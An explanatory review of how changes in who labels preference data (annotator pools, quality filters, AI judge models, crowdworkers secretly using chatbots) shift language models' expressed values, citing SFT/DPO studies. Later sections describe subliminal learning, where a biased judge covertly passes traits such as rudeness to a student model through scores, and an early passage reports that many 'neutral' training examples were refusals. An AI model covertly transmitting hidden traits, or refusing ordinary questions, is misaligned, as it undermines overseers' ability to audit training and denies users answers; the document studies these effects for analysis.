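Bhatia and colleagues used 550 open-ended questions and reached a seemingly different conclusion, that SFT sets a model's values and later preference training rarely changes them.

Bhatia and colleagues' SFT results match the theory. Models trained on WildChat became more neutral, and models trained on Alpaca became more supportive. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach a position on immigration, but among examples related to the test topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. When they examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, they found that 62% were refusals or something similar, while 38% gave a balanced answer. So a model may learn "neutrality" on immigration largely by learning to decline the question.

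Bhatia and colleagues then continued training these models on two popular public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method long used for RLHF, and SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. They describe the drift as minimal to none. Most changes were modest, such as a fall of 0.13 in the probability of a neutral answer on abortion after DPO on UltraFeedback. But on the same data, SimPO raised the probability of supporting climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, changes a developer would probably want to know about.

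They propose that this happens because the two answers in a pair rarely differ in values. They estimated the stance of each answer in both datasets and found that the two answers in most pairs took similar stances and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone.

To test this, the researchers built a dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers took opposite stances. A model wrote one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and the researchers labelled either all the supportive answers or all the opposing ones as preferred. DPO had a far larger effect on this dataset. In a small Llama model already trained on WildChat, the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53 when the labels favoured support, and the probability of opposing it rose by 0.46 when they favoured opposition. On abortion, the corresponding increases were 0.84 and 0.90.

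Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already holds and only partly instils a new one. Not all topics follow this pattern. On the death penalty, the same model moved by 0.81 towards opposition but only 0.30 towards support. On racism, it hardly moved in either direction. They also report that a smaller β kept DPO models closer to their starting point, the reverse of what the DPO formula implies. The formula describes the result of training to completion, so a run that stops sooner need not follow it.

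PPO barely changed the values of the WildChat-trained Llama model, even on the deliberately opposed answers. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. The learning rate may also matter, since they ran PPO and SimPO at a twentieth of the rate they used for DPO. PPO changed an Alpaca-trained model much more, raising its opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. It is unclear which model this was, because the paper gives identical drift figures for its Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, almost certainly a copying error.

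### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies seem to disagree mostly because their preference pairs differed. Every DPO pair in the experiment by Liu and colleagues set one group's answer against the other's, so every label carried information about opinion. Few labels in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF did. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs whose answers disagreed, DPO changed their models' values a lot too.

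In the formula, $p$ is the share of labels favouring one opinion among pairs whose answers take different sides. Pairs whose answers agree can shift the model's stance only indirectly, for example if judges prefer a confident tone and confident answers tend to take a position.

The effect of changing the annotators therefore depends on what they are judging. Replacing half of them may have little effect on a model's politics if they are comparing two versions of a cover letter, while a shift of a few percentage points in the labels could have a large effect if many of the pairs contain opposing answers on abortion. The overall composition of a batch is a poor measure of this risk unless the developer also knows how many pairs contain responses that differ on the value in question.

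The studies also agree that SFT strongly affects a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues found that it set a model's stances early in training, and Liu and colleagues found that a second round of it erased a preference that DPO on the same balanced data would have left in place. Changes in which people or models write the demonstration answers deserve at least as much attention as changes in which ones compare answers.

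Liu and colleagues measured the effect of small changes in the mix, but they used numbered options rather than written answers. Bhatia and colleagues tested written answers using artificial preference data that always favoured one side completely. Neither study shows how far a model's written opinions would move if the share of labels favouring one side fell from 52% to 48%. Both used models of at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

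### When a smaller share has a larger effect

A source can gain influence over a model when its share of the training data shrinks. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of this in small models trained on examples from a source with an unwanted trait. Alone, the examples had little or no effect. When the researchers added ordinary examples of the same kind, the models began to show the trait, but mainly on prompts containing a feature that had marked the original source. With the total amount of data held fixed, the effect was strongest when the source supplied an intermediate share, and it nearly vanished at 0% and 100%.

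Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. If every example has both the same task and the same identifying feature, the trait could be linked to either one, and training tends to link it to the task. The trait then does not appear in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. Adding examples that have the task but neither the feature nor the trait provides a contrast, so training links the trait to the feature instead. Unrelated data provide less contrast and usually had a weaker effect or none.

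Something similar could happen with feedback data if one vendor's prompts follow a recognisable template. Reducing that vendor's share from all of the data to a third might then make the model learn the vendor's habits more strongly, but only for prompts that look like the template. A test of the vendor's batch alone could miss this, as could a test of the final model that didn't include such prompts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

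This effect is probably not typical. Clarke and colleagues note that in earlier studies, adding clean data made no difference, weakened the unwanted effect or confined it to certain prompts. In their own language experiments, they trained two small models on example answers constructed for the purpose, instead of preference pairs. It is an open question whether a change in the mix of annotators can produce the same effect.

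## Changes in who the annotators are

A developer can replace much of its annotator pool within days, and several changed theirs abruptly in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 annotators while shrinking its team of generalists, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). The annotation team's Slack channel fell from more than 1,500 members on a Friday afternoon to just over 1,000 that evening, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The next morning, xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist annotators tenfold.

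Around that time, xAI gave its annotators tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* also lists tests on "personality and model behaviour" and on "shitposters and doomscrollers", so the company was assessing more than professional knowledge. By March 2026 it was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance*, 2026), but by June it had paused specialist hiring (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot*, 2026). None of these reports includes the annotators' judgments, so the effect on Grok's expressed values is unknown.

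### How a pool changes

Most of xAI's rivals rely on contractors from outside firms, so their pools also change when a business relationship ends. OpenAI began phasing out its work with the data-labelling firm Scale AI days after Meta invested in Scale, and Google reportedly planned to cut ties too (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Weeks later, Scale stopped working with 500 contractors, according to GovTech. In April 2026, Meta suspended its work with another vendor, Mercor, after hackers exposed information about how AI companies train their models (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). The reported reasons for these changes were commercial or security-related and did not involve how the annotators judged.

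Individual contractors' work may be even less stable. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer called Katya who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. Managers paused it two days later and then cancelled it. Within days she was on another project, rating conversations in which people in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising English. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who do such work include laid-off office workers, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The job market could therefore affect who judges a model's answers. Agencies also remove people, for instance for secretly using AI, as Tech Times UK reported in *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using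 AI* (2026).

Adding annotators from a new country can be hard because crowdwork platforms cover only part of the world (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wanted people from five countries to judge their models, but the platform Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The evaluators they recruited from India, Brazil and Japan were disproportionately young and male. "Annotators from India" may therefore mean a narrow group of Indians, and a different vendor could supply a different group.

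The composition of the data can also change while the list of annotators stays the same, because some people do far more work than others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, giving that person nearly ten times as much influence on the data. If that person left, a count of annotators by country would barely change.

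New instructions can change how annotators who stay from one round to the next judge answers, as in the earlier example of a guideline against flattery. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts asking annotators which answer best fits company policy with asking them whether most people would find an answer offensive.

Annotators may also get used to the task. For example, someone who has read a thousand confident answers may stop noticing overconfidence. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest evidence comes from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who looked in *Position* for people who had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. These ratings are unstable, but showing that annotators get used to the task would require a steady drift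 with experience.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If developers also recorded the time of each judgement, they could use the repeats to detect habituation.

### Different groups judging the same answers

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is the obvious place to look for group differences. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the dataset, 1,500 participants in 75 countries described themselves, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then wrote their own opening prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each conversation continued with the model the participant had rated highest.

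PRISM links ratings to people in unusual detail, but it is less suited to measuring the effect of a change in the annotator pool. More than 65% of its participants were white and over 40% came from the US or UK, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Participants also chose what to talk about, so if Brazilians rated answers lower than Britons did, they might have had stricter standards or asked harder questions.

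Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, avoided this problem by drawing everyone's items from one fixed set of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs. Each of the 1,095 participants, recruited in the US and Germany, rated five answers to gender-related prompts, so each pair had about three raters on average. Participants used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same answer disagreed at least slightly in 85% of cases.

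Some of that disagreement was between demographic and political groups. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than distances on the scale. If so, when a woman has a 50% chance of rating an answer above a given level of toxicity, an otherwise similar man has a 45% chance.

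An annotator's group is still only a crude guide to how that person will judge. Within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier attempt in which adding annotators' demographics did not help a fine-tuned language model predict individual ratings. Two pools with identical demographics can therefore judge differently.

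### Models trained on different groups' ratings

A difference in labels affects users only if training carries it into the model. Ali and colleagues tested this by using DPO to fine-tune seven models, with one to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They used the same number of ratings from each of the two groups in a comparison. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers.

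| Groups compared | Difference in their labels | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated answers 18% less toxic | Women's model was 3.5 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware | Liberals' model was 4.9 points more emotionally aware |
| White and Black participants | Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware | White participants' model was 4.6 points more emotionally aware |

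For emotional awareness, the ratings and the trained models' scores moved in opposite directions. If a developer replaced liberal raters with conservative ones, the average emotional-awareness rating in the new batch would rise, but the model trained on it would score lower. One possible explanation is that the stricter group in each comparison identified more problems for training to correct. Conservatives and Black participants were more likely to call an answer emotionally aware, and men were less likely to call one toxic, so their ratings may have done less to improve the model.

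Another explanation is that GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as White or liberal raters do, so a model trained on their ratings would score higher because it matched the judge. Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but this doesn't rule out a lean towards one group. Either way, the gaps of three to five points came from replacing one group entirely with another. They were also confined to the quality that the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

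Agarwal and colleagues tested differences between countries, using artificial preference data based on real survey answers. Language models wrote everyday dilemmas for 2,000 respondents in 20 countries, with one answer that fitted the respondent's stated values and one that did not, producing about 500,000 preference pairs. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

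The labels kept much of the difference between countries. A simple classifier identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from their original survey answers and 78% of the time from their preference pairs, compared with 20% by chance. Training also narrowed the gap between a model's scores on 900 new dilemmas and its country's scores in an older study of national cultures, by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India).

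But the five models remained much more alike than the five countries. They preserved only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, or 30% with supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. The DPO formula can produce both this narrowing and the amplification that Liu and colleagues found. With β at 0.1 and an evenly split starting model, it greatly widens a small gap between label shares on either side of 50%, but it narrows a gap between two clear majorities for the same answer. If 60% of the labels from one country and 80% from another favour the same answer, both trained models would give that answer at least 98% of the time, so the 20-point gap would shrink to less than two points.

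Agarwal and colleagues also tested models on dilemmas not seen in training. On such dilemmas, Liu and colleagues likewise found that models moved less than their data did. A new group of annotators is therefore likely to matter most on questions where it changes which answer the majority prefers, even if it disagrees little with the old group on average.

A more varied pool of annotators will also have little effect if the candidate answers are too alike. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, which found that preferences varied much less among 21 leading models than among the people surveyed.

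### Quality filters

Developers routinely remove annotators whose work looks poor, which may include people who contradict themselves, disagree with other annotators, or fail test items with known answers. If the people removed tend to hold different views from those who remain, removing them changes the mix of opinions in the data, just as hiring from another country would.

A screening test can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. Suppose applicants must match the developer's verdict on at least 15 of 20 test pairs, and people in group A match it 80% of the time while people in group B match it 70% of the time. If the test pairs are independent, about 80% of group A's applicants pass, compared with 42% of group B's. If equal numbers apply from each group, the resulting annotator pool would be 66% group A.

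Ghafouri and colleagues found a link between consistency and opinion in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)]}$$

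The ratio is the variance of a person's ratings within a theme divided by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average harm rating, by about 6.6 points if the halves are the same size. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the shift as over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves.

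They then simulated verdicts from panels of five annotators, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they count 17 prompts that flipped when only the consistent half judged and 11 that flipped when only the inconsistent half did, but they don't explain how they calculated the percentage. If it combines the two counts, removing only the inconsistent half would flip about 11% of prompts. Some prompts near the threshold would probably also flip if a random half of the pool were removed, but the simulation did not include that comparison.

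It is also unclear whether the people the filter removes are careless. Some annotators were clearly unreliable, including one who gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems that differed only in wording. But prompts within a theme can differ in how dangerous they are. Someone who considers most questions about self-harm acceptable and a few very harmful will have a high variance within that theme, while someone who rates them all as harmful will have a low one. The ratio may partly measure how finely a person distinguishes between cases, or how permissive they are, in which case a developer who filtered on it would be removing a point of view.

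Demographic monitoring would probably miss this change. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits, and found only small effects. A filter could therefore remove many permissive annotators while barely changing the shares of women, conservatives or Americans. A Kitagawa decomposition by demographic group would then attribute the stricter verdicts to a change in judgement, even though no annotator had changed their mind. To check the filter's effect, the developer could compare the verdicts of the annotators it kept with those of the annotators it removed, ideally on the same items.

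Filtering items instead of people can also change what a model learns. Ali and colleagues trained models to be less toxic. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.158 when they used the majority verdict, and by 0.039 when they kept only answers on which all raters agreed. The last figure may partly reflect a shortage of data, since full agreement was rare. Still, the gap between keeping every rating and using the majority verdict was larger than any gap between models trained on different groups' ratings.

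### When a shift in the pool is a fault

Suppose a developer replaces half of its general annotators with doctors. In the next batch, annotators more often prefer answers that state an exact dose of a medicine and answers that discuss assisted dying openly. The developer can measure both shifts, but it can't judge whether either is a problem without some idea of what the annotators are there to do.

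Coyne distinguishes three accounts of the annotators' role. On the first, annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. On the second, they provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. On the third, they have some authority to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. Each account implies a different way to assess the arrival of the doctors.

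| Account | The change is a fault if | What the developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The pool matches the designers' verdicts less well | The designers' own labels for a sample |
| Evidence about facts | The pool is less accurate | Cases with a known answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | The pool reflects those views less well | A survey of that community |
| Authority | The pool no longer represents the public | How the annotators were chosen |

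Under the extension account, the developer may overrule or dismiss the doctors if it disagrees with them. OpenAI took roughly this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This approach keeps responsibility with the company and suits matters of style, such as how excited a chatbot should sound. But it lets a small, unelected group decide contested questions for everyone who uses the model. Monitoring can also miss changes in the designers' own views, because the labels they use as a standard change too.

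On the evidence account, the new preference for exact doses looks like an improvement, provided the doctors are right about the doses. The account is much less helpful on assisted dying, where reasonable people continue to disagree. Coyne argues that when no independent standard settles a question, a verdict on it isn't evidence of anything. The developer could instead ask what the public thinks, but doctors are a poor sample of the public. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. In that case, even a representative pool's answers would not reveal a stable public view.

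If annotators have authority, the doctors' arrival is a fault even if they are well informed and the designers like the result, because medical expertise does not entitle anyone to speak for the public. A fresh random sample of citizens, however, could legitimately reverse the previous verdicts. The most serious doubt about this account is whether people can have any authority over a company that selects, instructs and pays them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone. A company could in principle do the same, but an agency usually has legal protection, whereas Mercor's client could end Katya's project without warning.

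Early commercial pools were not representative either. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while Anthropic's were largely white. On the authority account, the starting pool would therefore already be flawed, and a shift away from it might be an improvement.

The accounts also differ on how to interpret a common warning sign, a fall in agreement among annotators. Lodoen and Orchard report agreement of 76% among annotators OpenAI had selected partly for agreement, and 63% among those Anthropic had chosen for their writing. Lower agreement suggests a problem if everyone is supposed to apply the designers' standard or identify a fact. If the annotators are supposed to represent a divided public, it may simply mean that the pool has become more representative.

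Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different kinds of question. People with relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, people who reflect community standards would judge offensiveness, and a representative panel would judge political controversy. Under this approach, the developer with the new doctors would keep their verdicts on doses and send the assisted-dying questions to someone else. It would also set a separate alert for each kind of question and decide what counts as a fault before the new batch arrives. Otherwise, the team could call a shift "better quality" or "bias" depending on whether it likes the new answers.

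Coyne also warns about companies that describe their annotators one way and manage them another. A developer might say its model reflects the public's values while removing annotators who disagree with its staff. Each round of filtering would bring the annotator pool closer to the company's own views and raise its internal agreement scores.

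## Changes in the share of AI feedback

A developer who finds annotators slow or expensive can give part of their work to a judge model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. About one million pairs, roughly 4%, came from a stage that involved people. Models alone labelled and filtered the rest.

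The AI share and the choice of judge can both change between rounds. The AI share in a developer's records may be too low, because some annotators submit a chatbot's work as their own.

### How a judge model gives a verdict

Most judge models either compare two answers or score one answer at a time. Judges tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and answers that resemble their own writing, as Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. One remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and average the results.

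*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the two answers in random order, asks each of several models to judge them repeatedly, and then merges the verdicts across models. Asking the same model again averages out chance variation but not the model's consistent preferences, which only verdicts from other models can offset.

When an AI judge scores answers, how it ranks them may matter more than how strict it is. GRPO, for example, compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so taking two points off every score would have no effect on training. If the judge started ranking cautious answers higher, that would change what the model learns.

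### Why one judge's errors don't average out

Individual quirks partly cancel in a large pool of annotators. Suppose people differ in how much they favour long answers, with a standard deviation $s$ of 10 percentage points around the average person. If $n$ judges do equal amounts of work and any two judges' quirks have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the whole batch's lean is

$$s_{\text{batch}} = s\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

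The table assumes that judge models vary as much as people do.

| Who judges the batch | Correlation between judges | Standard deviation of the batch's lean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 0 | 1.0 points |
| Three judge models | 0 | 5.8 points |
| Three judge models | 0.5 | 8.2 points |
| One judge model | – | 10.0 points |

A single judge model's biases carry over in full to the batch, however many pairs it labels. Adding more judge models helps less if they learned from similar data and so share the same biases. Large pools of human raters also keep any bias that most people share, such as a preference for flattery.

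A judge model is not necessarily less accurate than a person. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers classify texts from 14 political science studies under the same written rules. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and more often than the crowd workers did. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the students, and clearer rules increased agreement between models and students. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement with a human label often reflects an ambiguous case rather than a mistake by the model.

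Ambiguous cases may matter most for a model's expressed values. If people are evenly split between two answers, the labels from a pool of annotators reflect that split, but a judge model that leans slightly towards one answer may choose it every time, making the labels unanimous.

### Replacing the judge while the AI share stays the same

Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers. They all agree on 800 pairs and split evenly on the other 200, where one answer in each pair is more cautious. Judges X and Y both match people on the 800, but on the other 200, X always picks the more cautious answer and Y always picks the other one. Each judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, as often as two randomly chosen people agree with each other.

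If the developer replaces X with Y, the AI share and the judge's agreement with people stay the same, but the AI label on every contested pair flips. If AI supplies half of all labels, the share of labels favouring caution on those pairs falls from 75% to 25%.

AI judges can get similar scores on one measure and different scores on another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 67.7% and 67.3% at matching human preferences, but 59.8% and 64.8% on JudgeBench, which uses pairs from difficult tasks such as coding.

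If a developer replaces AI model X with model Y as a source of feedback and records them separately, X's share will drop to zero and Y will appear as a new source. If the developer records both as "AI", the Kitagawa formula will attribute the effect of the switch to a change in judgement. It will do the same if a provider updates a model without changing its name.

A new judge model is easier to check than a new group of annotators, because the developer can have it label the previous round's pairs and compare each verdict with the old judge's. This takes little compute. Contested pairs need a separate comparison, because agreement on the many easy pairs can hide a complete reversal on the contested ones.

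### Raising the AI share

Skywork's developers tested the parts of their process separately and concluded that human labels and AI labels guided by human examples both improved their reward models. Their benchmarks cover qualities such as correctness, safety and resistance to stylistic bias, so they reveal little about how a larger share of AI labels would change a model's opinions.

Suppose 48% of people favour answer A on a contested question, and a judge model always picks A. If the AI share of labels rises from zero to 10%, the share favouring A rises from 48% to 53.2%. According to the DPO formula, with β at 0.1, a model that starts evenly split between the two answers and is trained to completion would give answer A roughly 78% of the time instead of 31%. Real training usually stops short of this, but even a small AI share can change which answer has the majority of labels.

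The AI share is also an imperfect measure of how much influence people have. In the first stage of the Skywork process, the reward model was trained on AI labels. The human-checked pairs were used to test it and as examples for the AI judges, so a few human verdicts guided many AI ones. In the second stage, a pair could enter the dataset without a new label if the reward model assigned high enough confidence to the existing one. An error in that reward model could therefore affect which of tens of millions of pairs were kept.

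Published shares of human and AI feedback are hard to compare because developers may define "human" differently. Skywork let its annotators consult search engines and AI assistants as long as they made the final decision, and it counted the result as human annotation. Another developer might count the same work as AI-assisted.

### Traits hidden in a judge's labels

A developer could discover the preferences described so far by reading the answers the judge chose. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a less visible effect, called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the same model trained on those lists also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned an animal. Two papers from 2026 report that a biased judge can also pass on a preference just by ranking what another model has written.

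Magistrali and colleagues used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. One copy, the student, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The researchers instructed the other, the judge, to love cats, lions or pandas. They measured how much this instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to each continuation, then labelled the continuation with the largest increase "chosen" and the one with the smallest "rejected". They then trained one student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

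After DPO, the two students' preference for the judge's animal on multiple-choice questions differed by 13.3 points for cats, 13.2 for lions and 1.4 for pandas. Supervised fine-tuning on just the chosen or just the rejected continuations produced gaps of 1.2 to 2.3 points. A second round of judging and training widened the gaps under supervised fine-tuning, to between 1.9 and 3.7 points, but narrowed them for all three animals under DPO. The paper's abstract mentions the widening but not the narrowing.

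This design isolates the effect of the animal instruction by subtracting the judge's other preferences, which an ordinary pipeline would not do. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more realistic judge that named the continuation it preferred, but the results were inconsistent. With the cat instruction, the student trained on the reversed labels favoured cats more on every question, the opposite of the expected result.

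In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score as the reward. Their student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. They trained the students with GRPO, rewarding each list according to the probability the judge assigned to it. The judge was a copy of the student that had been given a favourite animal through an instruction or extra training. Kim and Choi paired each run with one whose judge had a different favourite and compared the two students, which cancels out changes that either judge would have caused.

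There were 48 combinations of two students, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two because too few of the student's lists followed the rules. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student moved towards its own judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 could be a false alarm.

The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by a factor of 1.07, enough to turn an even split into about 52 to 48. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 of the combinations, the choice of animal appeared to change in two, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

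In two combinations, they also tested what carried the preference by removing only the difference between the two judges' scores from the reward. The transfer disappeared, although training changed the students about as much as before. That difference made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward, so a check of the judge's average behaviour could easily miss it. With the invented words, the difference included slightly higher scores for words that shared letters with the animal's name.

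Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations when the judge came from the other model family, or in any of 16 tests with larger, eight-billion-parameter judges. Across the 46 combinations, the average effect with the other family's judges was about an eighth of the effect with the student's own model as judge. The margin of error includes zero, but also effects up to about a third of the same-model effect.

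The researchers then replaced the animals with traits a developer might worry about, such as rudeness and harshness. By the end of training, six of the 12 combinations showed a reliable effect, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's trait. The answers implied by the students' probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point.

Kim and Choi propose checking a judge before training by having it score a sample of the student's own outputs. The check measures whether a named trait affects those scores, and whether the outputs it favours would push the student towards the trait. The three combinations with the weakest push showed no transfer. For the other combinations, the check predicted the initial direction of change, but not always the final result.

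### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of that addition. In *Subliminal Learning Is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer of animal preferences was usually strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

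The effect also depended on the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. One Qwen model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training with its default system prompt, it named wolves in 50% of answers with that prompt and 13% with no system prompt.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. They trace most of the effect to one direction in the model's internal activity. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity along that direction, and the student learns a similar shift from the teacher's text. Different models represent the same concept in different ways, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

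Both papers trained students on text written by a biased teacher, so neither tested whether a judge's scores can pass on a trait without LoRA. Kim and Choi's settings suggest that they trained the whole model, in which case transfer through text does not require LoRA. Nief, Blank and their colleagues counted answers that named the animal, while Kim and Choi detected changes in probability that were mostly too small to alter an answer. Counting answers could therefore have missed a faint effect under full training.

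On this evidence, hidden transfer is most plausible when the judge and the student share a base model, which may happen when a laboratory uses its own models as judges. It still looks like a smaller risk than the judge's visible preferences, which can change the majority on contested questions regardless of the judge's model family.

### AI work submitted as human

A developer may not know what share of the labels it bought from people were made with AI. The best-known early estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to recognise summaries written by ChatGPT. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

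That range comes from two settings of the classifier, one strict and one lenient. With only 46 summaries from 44 workers, the uncertainty across both is much wider, from 20% to 61%.

A larger study followed within weeks, with results published later in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. It gave a similar task to 161 workers on Prolific and estimated AI use at 33% to 35%. In a second experiment with 720 workers, asking them directly not to use AI and showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers whether they had used AI would have missed much of it, since only 11 of 31 workers with other strong evidence of AI use admitted it.

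More recent evidence shows that the problem has continued, but does not give a reliable rate. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. This is a share of researchers, not of responses, and some of the others may have missed it. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to help fill in the survey itself. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions.

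### Does this apply to choosing between two answers?

All of these figures concern written text, and the 33% to 46% range is a poor guide to preference data. Summarising an abstract is an almost ideal task to hand to a chatbot, but choosing between two short answers takes one click, which is quicker than copying both into a chatbot. Annotators are more tempted to use one when the answers are long or technical, or when they must explain their choice. Browser tools that read the page automatically could remove the extra effort of copying. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicts that AI use will spread to multiple-choice tasks, but its experiments did not test any.

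Hidden use would also be harder to detect, because a bare choice contains no text to analyse. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with careful human coders more than crowd workers did, so an annotator who secretly relied on a model might look unusually reliable. An ordinary quality check that removes people for disagreeing with others could then raise the share of AI feedback.

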